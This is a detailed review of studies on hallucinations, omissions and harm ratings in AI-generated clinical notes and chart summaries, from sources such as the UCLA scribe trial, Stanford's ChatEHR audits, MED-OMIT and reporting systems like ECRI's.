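*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of two commercial scribes at the University of California, Los Angeles. For two months from November 2024, 238 physicians in 14 specialties used Microsoft's DAX Copilot, used Nabla, or wrote notes as usual. Nabla cut the time spent writing notes by 9.5% relative to the control group, and DAX made no significant difference.

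The trial gives much weaker evidence on accuracy. In a survey, the physicians rated how often they noticed clinically significant inaccuracies on a five-point scale. The averages were 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, close to "occasionally", and the trial's preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, reports no significant difference between them (p = 0.68). The most common problems were omissions and wrong pronouns, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*.

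An answer of "occasionally" doesn't give an error rate, because a physician who used the scribe ten times and another who used it two hundred times could both choose it. It also leaves out errors the physician didn't notice. Randomization doesn't help, because the control group had no AI drafts to rate. The physicians used the scribes in roughly 15,000 visits and reported one mild safety event, but an event could be counted only if someone recognized its cause.

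Reviewers in Palm and Pepin (2025) read the notes and found hallucinations in 31% of those written by an ambient scribe. This is lower than the 42% for GPT-4's emergency summaries, but the studies differ in source material, note length and reviewers' standards, so the lower rate is weak evidence of progress.

The best recent evidence on chart summaries comes from Stanford, where Shah and colleagues sampled a tenth of ChatEHR conversations from September 9 to December 1, 2025. The sample included 719 summaries that clinicians had requested in the course of their work. These summaries contained an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies, and half had at most one error of either kind. A pilot sample from July had similar averages of 0.74 and 1.75.

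ChatEHR's 2.33 errors per summary cannot be compared fairly with GPT-4's 0.58 in the emergency department. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked ChatEHR's summaries instead of a clinician, and it was instructed to reject any fact that the record supports only with outside knowledge. The judge saw at most 200 retrieved passages for each piece of a summary, so a fact recorded elsewhere in a long chart could be marked as unsupported. ChatEHR's task was also harder, since it may summarize years of records, while GPT-4 had a single note. The Stanford figures are therefore useful for tracking ChatEHR over time but are a poor basis for ranking it against other systems.

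Altered statements were about twice as common as unsupported ones at Stanford, while in the emergency summaries unsupported statements were almost five times as common as altered ones. Chart length may explain part of the difference, since a long chart contains many more dates, values and names to confuse. The judge's instructions may also contribute, because they class changing a "probable" diagnosis to "definite" as an inaccuracy.

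A recent paper may test an outdated model. *CuraView* (2026) reports that an automatic detector flagged 45 of 154 sentences (29%) in 25 discharge summaries, but no physician confirmed the flags. The summaries were written by Meditron-7B, a small open medical model well behind the current state of the art. Clinicians do not yet seem to have published a comparable audit of summaries by the leading 2026 models. The share of summaries with an inaccuracy fell from 36% with GPT-3.5 to 10% with GPT-4, which suggests that newer models would make fewer errors on the same task. But hospitals are giving newer models harder tasks, so it is not yet known whether they make fewer errors in practice.

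### Why models add and change information

LLMs learn to produce text that is plausible in its context. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) explains that further training often aims at accuracy, but a fluent sentence can still be false or go beyond the evidence. In a summary, this matters most where the source differs from what would be expected. Few researchers have tested the causes directly, so the more specific explanations below are largely inferred from the pattern of errors.

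One such place is where the record lacks information. Discharge summaries usually mention follow-up, so a model is likely to write about it even when the note doesn't. This would explain why both GPT-4 studies found so many unsupported statements in the plan. Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, offer a clearer case. They trained small models on 1,900 German reports of thrombectomy, a procedure that removes a clot from a brain artery through a catheter, and tested them on 100 more. The findings did not always give the number of attempts the doctors had needed. One model, Gemma, reported a number in 56 summaries and got it right in 23 (41%), while another, Mistral, reported one in only 38 but got it right in 29 (76%).

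In one example from the same study, the doctors had recorded a bleed during the procedure that stopped without treatment. None of the models' summaries mentioned the bleed, and they reported no complication. The training summaries were supposed to state whether complications had occurred. If most of the procedures went smoothly, "no complications" would have been the most likely ending for a summary regardless of the findings.

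Models also confuse similar items. Between 23% and 25% of the thrombectomy summaries contained a hallucination, and about three-quarters of these errors involved the wrong side of the body or the wrong blood vessel. Eminovic and colleagues suggest that models combine these terms incorrectly because the reports repeat them so often and use so many names for vessel segments. In the emergency department, GPT-4 similarly described a former drinker who had never smoked as a former smoker. In a manual review of the Stanford pilot, most errors concerned the order of events, numbers, who had done what, or the overall direction of care.

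The mix of hallucination types depends on the material being summarised. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, from a Japanese hospital, classifies 19 hallucinations using the Tortus categories. Twelve were contextual errors and none were negations, whereas negations were the second most common type in the Tortus team's data.

When an AI condenses a patient record, it can drop words that express uncertainty. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* gives the example of a "possible drug reaction" that becomes a "drug allergy". A doctor who later reads the summary may avoid a drug that the patient could safely take.

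Speech recognition is a further source of error in scribes. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account of Epic's scribe in a Dutch-speaking cardiology clinic, reports that the scribe wrote the stomach drug pantoprazole as "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, and turned the blood pressure drug nebivolol into a report that the patient was having no fun. A reader will notice plant care in a medication list, but the second error is more troublesome because lack of enjoyment is a plausible symptom and the note omits the drug.

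### Effects of the prompt

GPT-4 made its 48 additions even though the prompt in the emergency study ended with an instruction not to include any information that was not in the note.

In the Tortus experiments, GPT-4 made fewer major errors when the prompt was more detailed. The prompt in experiment 3 included a warning that every decision was a matter of life or death and an instruction to write an "ultra concise" note. The prompt in experiment 8 dropped the warning and included instructions to list each medicine with its dose, frequency and indication, include important negative findings, preserve quantities, and mark a problem's status as unknown if the transcript didn't give it. Major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1 over 25 notes, major omissions from 24 to 10, and minor omissions from 114 to 74.

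In a separate series, GPT-4 had to fill in fixed fields that an electronic record could import. Between the first version and the last, the team added style rules and restricted the headings. Major omissions fell from 61 to zero and minor ones from 130 to 54, while hallucinations fell only from 4 to 3. The experiments provide good evidence that prompts can reduce omissions but little evidence about unsupported statements, which were already too rare in 25 notes for a fall of one or three to mean much. Experiment 8 had slightly more hallucinations than the original product prompt, though most were minor.

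In experiment 5, GPT-4 broke the transcript into a list of short facts and then wrote the note from the list. This produced more hallucinations and omissions than experiment 3. Major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and minor ones from 5 to 29, while major omissions rose from 24 to 47 and minor ones from 114 to 188. A likely reason is that mistakes and gaps in the list carried over into the note, and that the isolated facts lacked the context that shows how they fit together.

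Some related evidence suggests that intermediate text can introduce errors. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025), an LLM judge found hallucinations in 7.7% of the step-by-step reasoning that GPT-4o wrote for clinical tasks, and in 23–28% for three open models. Those tasks did not involve writing summaries, and newer models reason far better. One failed prompt also doesn't show that other forms of extraction would fail, such as the one in Verma and colleagues' heart failure system.

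The gains from better prompts may be smaller on new consultations. Asgari and colleagues used the results of each experiment to design later ones, compared the versions on the same transcripts, and picked experiments 8 and 11 as the best. Some of the improvement could be specific to those 25 conversations, and choosing the best of many attempts tends to overstate how well it performs. Williams and colleagues avoided this by developing their prompt on one sample of 100 visits and scoring it on another.

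Sometimes the better remedy is to stop using the model for the task. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool for several hospitals in Taiwan whose model occasionally produced an average body temperature that appeared nowhere in the record. The developers tightened the prompt to forbid new values and required a nurse to confirm each note, but they still judged the remaining risk unacceptable for vital signs. The software now displays the recorded measurements directly, and the model summarizes only narrative material such as radiology reports.

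## Omissions in AI summaries

Every summary leaves out most of its source, as it should. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to compare the notes from 5,000 hospital admissions with the clinician-written hospital course for each. About 6% of the sentences in the notes appeared directly in the clinician's account, either verbatim or paraphrased. Another 30% were indirectly related to it, and 64% were unrelated.

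Leaving out a fact is an error only if the reader needs it for the task at hand and cannot get it from the rest of the summary. A summary that omits an overdue cervical screening test can be complete for the emergency doctor setting a woman's broken wrist but incomplete for the family doctor planning her care for the year. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) deals with this by having clinicians choose a short list of key facts and testing the summary against that list instead of the whole record. This gives a clear answer for each listed fact but cannot detect the omission of a fact they left off the list.

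### Physicians' comments at UC San Diego

In August and September 2024, six emergency medicine physicians and four primary care physicians at UC San Diego Health tried Epic's chart summary tool on recent patient records to assess its safety before deployment. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) analyzed their feedback in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*.

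The tool could summarize hospital discharge summaries, emergency physicians' notes and clinic notes, and the physicians could select which ones to include. The original March 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the summary, using one fixed prompt for every specialty. The notes and the summary together had to fit into 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words.

The physicians rated 208 summaries, 133 positively and 75 negatively, and added free-text comments on 147. Two reviewers sorted the comments into 11 categories with substantial agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

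| Type of comment | Number |
|---|---|
| Accurate or relevant | 71 |
| Missing information | 46 |
| Token limits and other technical limitations | 27 |
| Formatting suggestions | 23 |
| Confusing information | 20 |
| Irrelevant information | 17 |
| Too long | 6 |
| Unsupported or wrong information | 5 |
| Slow to generate | 3 |
| Redundant information | 2 |
| Possible bias | 1 |

The physicians commented on missing information nine times as often as on unsupported or wrong information. This ratio doesn't measure error rates, because they wrote about whatever they noticed and nobody systematically compared each summary with its notes. With only ten physicians, one who cared a lot about completeness could also have shifted the totals. But omissions also made up most errors, between 54% and 86.3%, in three audits of AI scribes cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham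 and colleagues, 2026).

Physicians sometimes rated a summary positively and then criticized it in free-text comments, so a hospital that collected only the simple ratings would have learned less about what the summaries left out.

The paper contradicts itself about its most serious example of wrong information, which concerned a patient with aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve). The text says the summary changed "moderate" to "severe", but the physician's comment, quoted in a table, says the cardiology note had "severe" and the summary had "moderate". The comment is probably right, since it is the original report. Understating the disease could delay treatment of the valve, while overstating it could lead to treatment the patient doesn't need.

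The comment about bias concerned a summary that left out a patient's premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe form of premenstrual syndrome, even though her doctors had changed her medication for it. The physician wondered whether the model tends to omit symptoms that affect women. One case can't show whether it does, but it is a reason to compare omissions between groups of patients.

### Three causes of omissions

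Summaries omit some facts because the model never received the notes that contain them. One San Diego physician wrote that the token limit had restricted a summary to two notes. The tool's design also excluded some types of document, including nursing notes, so a fact recorded only by a nurse could not appear.

A newer evaluation suggests that omissions can happen on a large scale. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues on an Epic summary tool at a seven-hospital system. The tool produced 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters and used, on average, 5.8% of the available notes. These figures are second-hand, and the news account doesn't explain how the tool chose its notes. It says the tool ignored the other 94%, but much of that material may have been repetitive or irrelevant, so the share of notes used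 doesn't measure how much important information was lost.

The 12% in the headline comes from the same preprint. Bodanki and colleagues built an automated detector that split 671 summaries into 40,452 claims and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations, or about 7 of the 60 claims in an average summary. Yesil Science calls these claims fabricated, which may be too strong, since detectors of this kind often flag altered statements too. The researchers had validated the detector against physicians on only five summaries. Its results differed from theirs on 9 of 295 claims, which is good, but five summaries are too few to show how it performs across seven hospitals.

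In other cases the model omits a fact that is in the notes it was given. One San Diego summary didn't mention that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although the physician found this in one of the notes that the tool had summarized. GPT-4 also omitted facts from the single emergency notes that Williams and colleagues gave it and the short consultation transcripts that Asgari and colleagues used, so the length of the input alone doesn't explain such omissions.

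The prompt may also fail to suit the reader's specialty. Kahl and colleagues think their tool's single prompt contributed to the omissions, because emergency and primary care physicians look for different things in a chart. This explanation is plausible and fits the comments about irrelevant information. For example, one physician preparing for a colonoscopy visit got a list that included bunions and chicken pox. But the study didn't compare the standard prompt with one written for a specialty, so it can't show how many omissions a better prompt would have prevented.

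A hospital can often work out which cause applies. If the software logs the text it sends to the model, staff can check the log for the missing fact. If the fact is absent, the selection of notes needs fixing. If it is present, staff can rerun the same notes with a prompt for the reader's specialty. Each prompt needs several runs, because output varies and the fact may appear in a second summary by chance. According to Yesil Science, only 37.9% of 385 pairs of regenerated summaries had the same meaning.

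### Weighting a missing fact

Counting omissions gives a missing blood result the same weight as a missing mention of a holiday. In *MED-OMIT*, Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023) proposed weighting each missing fact by its effect on the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. They developed the method at the telehealth company Curai Health for the patient history section of visit notes.

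GPT-4 carries out each step. It extracts a list of facts from the conversation between doctor and patient and marks those wholly or partly missing from the note. It also uses the conversation to produce a differential diagnosis of up to ten conditions. It then gives each fact two scores.

- **Importance** is 1 if the fact is critical to the differential diagnosis, 0.5 if it is important and 0.1 otherwise.
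- **Uniqueness** depends on how many other facts provide the same evidence. GPT-4 groups the facts that support or count against each diagnosis through the same bodily mechanism, and a fact in a group of *n* scores 1/*n*.

The weight of a missing fact is the higher of the two scores, and the score for the note is the sum of these weights:

Omission score = sum, over all missing facts, of max(importance, uniqueness)

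Uniqueness gives weight to evidence for unlikely diagnoses. If fever, headache and chills all point to the same inflammatory response, each has a uniqueness of one-third, because a doctor who reads about only two of them can still suspect the response. A fact that is the only evidence for a rare disease has a uniqueness of 1, however unlikely the disease is.

The paper's main example is a 49-year-old woman with fatigue and dizziness. GPT-4's note left out five facts, with weights totaling 1.8. Her low hemoglobin, which could explain the fatigue, had a weight of 1, and her slightly reduced heart function had a weight of 0.5. A trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers, and the absence of breathlessness had weights of 0.1 each. If the differential diagnosis had included Lyme disease and the trip had been the only evidence for it, the trip's weight would have risen to 1 and the total to 2.7.

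Three doctors reviewed 330 facts from 60 conversations. They agreed with GPT-4 in 80% of cases on whether a fact was missing and in 89.3% on how important it was. The second figure is weaker evidence of agreement because the doctors saw GPT-4's importance rating before giving their own and could agree by leaving it unchanged. They judged whether a fact was missing without seeing an answer first.

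Judging an omission by its effect on the differential diagnosis makes sense when the doctor doesn't yet know what is wrong. It is less suitable for a discharge summary, where the diagnosis may be settled and the important facts concern what happens next. A penicillin allergy may support no diagnosis on the list, so its weight could be 0.1, even though omitting it could lead to a dangerous prescription. In an audit of 565 notes from three commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes, and the largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medications. A hospital could keep the structure of MED-OMIT but replace the differential diagnosis with the decisions its own readers have to make.

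### Why omissions are hard to find

To find omissions in a summary, a checker has to go through the whole record, decide which facts the summary's reader needs, and look for each of them in the summary. Checking a claim is a narrower task because the checker knows what to look for. If the summary attributes anemia to a stomach ulcer, the checker can search the record for "ulcer", and one clear passage may be enough to confirm it. Showing that the claim is unsupported takes longer, because the ulcer could be anywhere in the record under another name.

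The difference grows with the length of the record. The hospital stays that Lin and colleagues used for OmitEHR averaged about 580 sentences of notes each. But one in five patients arrives at hospital with a record about as long as *Moby Dick*, or 206,000 words, according to *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*. Reading that at 250 words a minute would take nearly 14 hours, which is more time than a doctor who needs a summary would have.

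LLM judges have the same difficulty, even when the source is short. Fox, of the AI evaluation company Composo, and colleagues built 500 pairs of consultation notes, each with an intact note and a copy containing a single error. The error was a missing fact in 298 copies and an added or altered fact in the other 202. A working judge should give the copy with the error a lower score. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight judge designs achieved 0.79–0.94 for added or altered content but only 0.50–0.63 for omissions. Rewording the instructions or combining several votes didn't make the judges usable.

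Checkers did better when they first had to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. This gave them specific facts to search for, rather than the open question of whether anything was missing. But the more sensitive of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with an omission, while raising false alarms on 6.2%. Omissions were especially hard to detect when the note still mentioned the fact elsewhere. For example, if a note no longer records an examination finding but its conclusion refers to that finding, the checker has to decide whether the reference is enough to inform the reader.

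LLMs also miss omissions outside medicine. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original document and an edited version. Fox and colleagues report that the models scored between 86.2% and 99.5% at finding insertions, depending on the type of text, and that scores fell by an average of 56.9% for deletions. One suggested explanation is that the attention mechanism, which an LLM uses to relate parts of a text to one another, has nothing to attend to where text is missing.

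People may not share this weakness to the same degree. Fox and colleagues cite a study with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. Physicians expect a note to contain certain things, so they may notice when one about chest pain lacks an electrocardiogram. They are less likely to notice that a summary omits a surprising fact from a long chart, such as an abnormal scan ordered by another department for an unrelated reason.

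A checker that reads the whole record can still miss important omissions if it misjudges what matters. OmitEHR learns from past admissions which kinds of sentence clinicians tend to include in their summaries. It ranks the sentences of a new record accordingly, and an LLM checks whether the AI summary covers the top 100. Lin and colleagues compared this with a pipeline in which an LLM rated the importance of every sentence. For each of 25 admissions, two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked possible omissions from each system. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 of OmitEHR's ten as important, compared with 3.32 of the other pipeline's. The other pipeline also cost about six times as much.

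The 5.64 is probably not a reliable count of separate missing facts. Two sentences can describe the same fact, and an omission counted if one clinician confirmed it, even if the other disagreed. OmitEHR is also trained on what clinicians wrote, so if they routinely leave out something important, it will learn to treat that as unimportant.

### Longer context windows and retrieval

A longer context window would let the model receive notes that are now left out. The window in San Diego held only 8,192 tokens. Kahl and colleagues point out that GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, accepts 400,000, almost 50 times as many. Such a model would probably eliminate most of the 27 comments about technical limitations, although Stanford's longest patient records would still not fit.

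A model can omit facts even when the whole record fits in its context window. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model with a context window of about a million tokens, wrote the 25 hospital courses in the OmitEHR study. The average admission, at 580 sentences, takes up a small fraction of that window, yet clinicians confirmed several omissions per summary. TechTarget reports similar results from a Stanford pilot that used the same model for discharge documentation. In physicians' feedback on 100 summaries, omissions were the most common error, at 25%, followed by inaccuracies at 20% and hallucinations at 2%. Omissions and hallucinations were less common than in GPT-4's emergency summaries and inaccuracies were more common, though the tasks and reviewers differed.

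More input can make it harder to select what to include, because the model has more facts to choose from but the summary does not get longer. Kahl and colleagues warn that larger context windows cost more, take longer and sometimes make the output more confused. They advise physicians to use the summaries as a starting point when time is short, not as a replacement for their own review of the chart.

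Retrieval takes the opposite approach, searching the record for passages relevant to a request and giving the model only those. This makes long records manageable and can work well when a clinician has a specific question. Gao, of the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, describes a randomized trial of Scout, a tool that searches the record and links each claim in its answer to the original data. Twenty participants from seven specialties worked through 200 structured cases, with evaluators who didn't know which answers had involved Scout. Within the trial's margin, answers written with Scout were no less complete than those written with the record alone.

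That is good evidence for answering questions, but a general summary doesn't start from a question. The software has to supply its own searches, and a passage that none of them finds never reaches the model. Developers can write standard searches for information readers nearly always need, such as allergies, pending results, and drugs stopped during the stay. A search for pending results would probably have found the lung biopsy that the invented summary left out, but a standard list is unlikely to include a search for trips to Vermont.

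## How the seriousness of an error is judged

A hospital can't judge from error counts alone how dangerous its summaries are, so researchers ask clinicians to rate each error's potential harm, meaning what could happen to the patient if nobody corrected it. The raters don't follow patients to see whether harm occurs.

### Scales of potential harm

The simplest method, used by Asgari and colleagues, separates major errors, which could change diagnosis or management, from minor ones. Doctors can apply it quickly, but the major grade is very broad, covering errors that could lead to an unnecessary blood test as well as those that could lead to a fatal drug dose.

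Williams and colleagues used a finer scale, adapted from one the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) designed for harm that has already occurred. One senior emergency physician scored every error in GPT-4's summaries.

| Score | Potential for |
|---|---|
| 0 | No harm |
| 1 | Emotional distress or inconvenience |
| 2 | Additional treatment |
| 3 | Temporary harm |
| 4 | Permanent harm, including greater susceptibility to disease |
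| 5 | Lifelong injury or disfigurement |
| 6 | Severe permanent harm |
| 7 | Death |

The full definitions of scores 4 and 5 both include lifelong physical or psychological injury, so two careful raters could agree about an error and still score it differently.

Physicians at the University of California, Davis, rated errors in drafts of their own visit notes from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk). *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) includes examples that show how much a rating depends on the patient. Faulty medication instructions scored from 2 to 5. "Take for one month", when the doctor had made continuing the medication conditional, scored 2. A wrong dose in the plan scored 4, and a false statement that the patient should continue the current metformin dose scored 5. The doctors knew these patients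 and may have had good reasons for their ratings, but an outsider can't check those reasons from the scores.

### The risk grid

A hospital also needs to know how likely an error is. Asgari and colleagues borrowed a grid from medical device safety that combines an error's consequence with its likelihood. The five levels of consequence are minor, significant, considerable, major and catastrophic. Inconvenience to one patient is minor, the death of one patient is major, and the deaths of several are catastrophic. "Major" has a narrower meaning here than in the two-grade split. Likelihood is the share of test notes that contain the error. Very low is below 1%, low is up to 10%, medium is up to 60%, high is up to 90%, and very high is above 90%.

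Suppose a developer tests a summarizer on 25 records and finds two kinds of error. In one summary, the patient is told to continue apixaban, a blood thinner that the hospital stopped after a brain bleed. Five others give the wrong year for an old gallbladder operation.

| | Blood thinner continued | Wrong year of surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Possible result | One patient bleeds to death | One patient is inconvenienced |
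| Consequence | Major | Minor |
| Frequency in the test | 1 of 25 (4%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| Likelihood | Low | Medium |

The wrong year is five times as common, but any sensible grid would rank the blood thinner error first. Context could change the ratings. If the year of a cancer operation determines when follow-up scans are due, getting it wrong would deserve a higher consequence level. The blood thinner error would be rated catastrophic if it came from a systematic fault that could kill several patients.

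The likelihood levels suit a small test better than a widely used product. An error in 0.5% of summaries has a very low likelihood, but at the 16 million uses a month that Epic reported in February, it would appear 80,000 times monthly. A small test can also miss a more common error. One that occurs in 11% of summaries, which is medium likelihood, would be absent from about one in twenty samples of 25 summaries.

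The grid also uses the likelihood of the error, which is different from the likelihood of an injury. The patient with the brain bleed comes to harm only if a clinician signs the summary and someone acts on it. *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* instead had physicians compare two summaries and estimate the extent and likelihood of harm if clinicians used the worse one. That is closer to what a hospital wants to know, but it relies on physicians' guesses instead of a count of errors.

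### Agreement between raters

There is little evidence on whether clinicians agree about the harm from summary errors. In the emergency study, the two reviewers initially agreed 92–96% of the time on whether an error was present, but only one physician scored harm, so agreement on harm could not be measured. At Davis, each doctor rated alone, and Taylor and colleagues call the ratings subjective.

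The most direct test, from Composo, compares a physician's grades with those of LLMs. Two models had graded missing facts as critical, supporting or peripheral. A physician co-author then graded 20 of the facts without seeing the models' grades. Fox and colleagues report that 14 grades matched and the other six were one step apart, for a weighted kappa of 0.63. With so few facts, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.86. The physician agreed with only three of the models' seven critical grades.

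But the models were not consistently too severe. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, reports that the same physician regraded 20 confirmed errors. The physician's grade matched the existing one on 16 and was higher on four.

Judgments about seriousness can also affect which errors a study counts. The audit's strict instructions let an AI reviewer dismiss a suspected error for several reasons, including that it was immaterial. The reviewer confirmed 9.3% of a sample of suspected errors under these instructions, while the same model with lenient instructions confirmed 79.0%.

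In other settings, agreement between people rating harm has varied. *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* tested an AHRQ harm scale on Korean nurses and found a kappa of only 0.21. In *Getting the whole story*, two researchers coding the harm described in patients' complaints reached a kappa of 0.63, but it was weighted to give partial credit for near matches. Expert panels rating the potential harm of medical advice in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) had 84% perfect or near-perfect concordance. Training and clear definitions probably explain some of the difference.

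A high rate of agreement between reviewers can be misleading when harm is rare. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, family doctors reviewing the same cases agreed 92.9% of the time on whether avoidable harm had occurred, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.12. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 92% agreement, because both reviewers answered "no harm" in nearly every case.

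Clinicians don't always agree on whether a summary is wrong. Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, had 31 clinicians in Flanders check the same 30 summaries. The median kappa between pairs of clinicians was 0.36, and consensus was weakest on medication, where mistakes can be especially dangerous. A harm score from one clinician is therefore best treated as an informed opinion.

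### What an average hides

The errors in GPT-4's emergency summaries had a mean harm score of 0.57 out of 7, but three of them scored 4 or more. Two were omissions, one of an emergency stroke alert and the other of an eye pressure measurement. The third, which scored 6, was the migraine that GPT-4 reported as vertigo probably caused by a stroke. It was one of 48 unsupported statements, which together received about 20 points. Without it, their average would fall from 0.42 to about 0.30.

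In GPT-4's emergency summaries, unsupported statements had the lowest average score of the three error types, below omissions (0.67) and inaccuracies (0.70). Many of these statements were sensible follow-up advice, which may explain their low scores. In the Tortus study, by contrast, an unsupported statement was more likely than an omission to be major.

The Davis team combined its ratings into a quality score out of 4. For each of four error types, a note lost 0.2 points per step of severity, so a note with a single error of the highest severity would still score 3. The median score was 4.0, even though 19 of the 356 notes (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5 for severity. Similarly, *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* reports an acceptable mean of 3.56 for correctness, but surgeons gave the lowest rating in 17 of 150 assessments.

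Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, tried to keep rare, severe errors visible. They tested seven commercial scribes on eight simulated consultations. Four doctors rated each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal), and the team converted the average rating, *w*, into an impact score:

Impact = e^w − e

Here e is about 2.718. A fatal error scores 146 and a negligible one, with a rating of 2, scores 4.67, so one fatal error counts as much as 31 negligible ones. If the ratings were added up instead, a fatal error would count as much as two and a half negligible ones. Giving severe errors this much more weight is a reasonable value judgment, but the team did not derive the weights from data on injuries.

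Averaging the doctors' ratings before converting them to impact also reduces the influence of a single high rating. If one doctor rates an error 5 and the other three rate it 2, the average is 2.75 and the impact is about 13. Converting each rating before averaging would give an impact of about 40.

Hallucinations were more often severe than omissions, with 18.8% rated 4 or higher compared with 5.3%, but omissions were so common that they made up 60% of all severe errors. A buyer would learn more from the number of errors at each severity level and the text of the worst ones than from any single score.

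### Plausible errors and copied errors

Rating an error as if nobody will correct it leaves out how easily a clinician would notice it. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch cardiology clinic whose scribe turned a drug name into "plant care". The clinic also found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft, after a patient had described their cancer history. The chemotherapy line is more dangerous because it fits the patient, so a later reader could believe that the cardiologist had considered and approved the treatment.

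In Draper and colleagues' test, four of the seven scribes each added one diagnosis that the clinician hadn't proposed, typically benign enlargement of the prostate in a consultation about prostate symptoms. Fox and colleagues found that two of three scribes had documented physical examinations for telephone calls, including one that described a rash. Someone who doesn't know that the visit took place by phone would see nothing wrong with such a sentence. A better rating of seriousness would include the chance that a reviewer misses the error.

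An error can also do harm long after the visit. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, two AI scribes drafted notes from simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and the other carried 12. Of the 10 mistakes in interpreting the patient's words, they carried over 8 and 10 respectively. The study was small and did not follow the errors beyond the first note.

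One Davis physician gave a severity rating of 3 to a false statement that a patient was taking methadone, an opioid. That rating may be right for a single visit. But if the statement stays in the chart, later summaries can repeat it faithfully, and an emergency doctor might rely on it years later when choosing a painkiller.

### Documented harm

There is very little public evidence that errors in AI-written summaries or visit notes have harmed patients, and there seems to be no well-documented public case of such an error injuring one.

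Errors have reached real records. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found scribes had got drug names and diagnoses wrong. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, describes a patient who found invented drug use in a medical letter. Such an entry could affect her later care, but a false record does not by itself show that a patient was injured. The UCLA trial of two scribes recorded only one safety event, which was mild.

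Some trackers define harm more loosely. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, runs a monitor that classifies news about AI with the help of AI-generated explanations. Its entry *AI Medical Scribe Software Raises Safety Concerns Amid Regulatory Rollback Proposals* (2026) counts clinicians' correction of errors, and even the potential for patient harm, as "realized harm". Another entry, *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations*, classifies a government audit as an incident without identifying an injured patient. Counting such entries as injuries would be a mistake.

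Court cases provide little evidence either. In September 2026, Healthcare Dive reported that there were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, warned in the article that this doesn't mean there are none, since such cases take a long time. One patient has sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, but the complaint is about recording without consent, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. WJLTA's *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes* says that for a malpractice claim, the AI must make a clinically significant error, the physician must miss it, the resulting note must fall below the standard of care, and the error must harm the patient.

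### Why missing reports are hard to interpret

In August 2026, ECRI, a US patient safety nonprofit, added a pathway for AI errors to its Problem Reporting Network, which has collected reports of faulty medical technology since 1972. Health workers can report a suspected error confidentially, even if someone caught it before it reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report and tells the sender what it found. ECRI says no central system in healthcare tracks how often AI tools produce wrong output or how often that output reaches patients.

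ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The survey covered all kinds of AI and didn't measure injuries, so it can't give a rate for summaries. The large share who were unsure is still informative, because a hospital would expect these people to know.

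An injury leads to a report only if someone notices that the record was wrong, traces the mistake to an AI draft, and decides to report it. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI drafts contributed to 100 injuries. If staff noticed the faulty record in 20 cases, traced four of those to the AI and reported one, the reporting system would contain one case. A small number of reports could therefore reflect either a safe tool or poor detection.

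Tracing the mistake may be the hardest step. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* quotes a speaker as saying there is still no standard way to detect when AI contributed to a safety event. A signed note may not show which sentences the AI wrote, and an omission leaves no text to check. Patients may also lack the evidence to prove an error. The American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a Washington judge ruled patients have no right to the recordings AI scribes make.

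Staff may also stay silent about errors they do recognize, particularly if they signed the note themselves. ECRI's list of the top patient safety concerns for 2026, which the health reporter Heath reproduces, ranks poor recognition and reporting of harm fifth and a culture of blame eighth.

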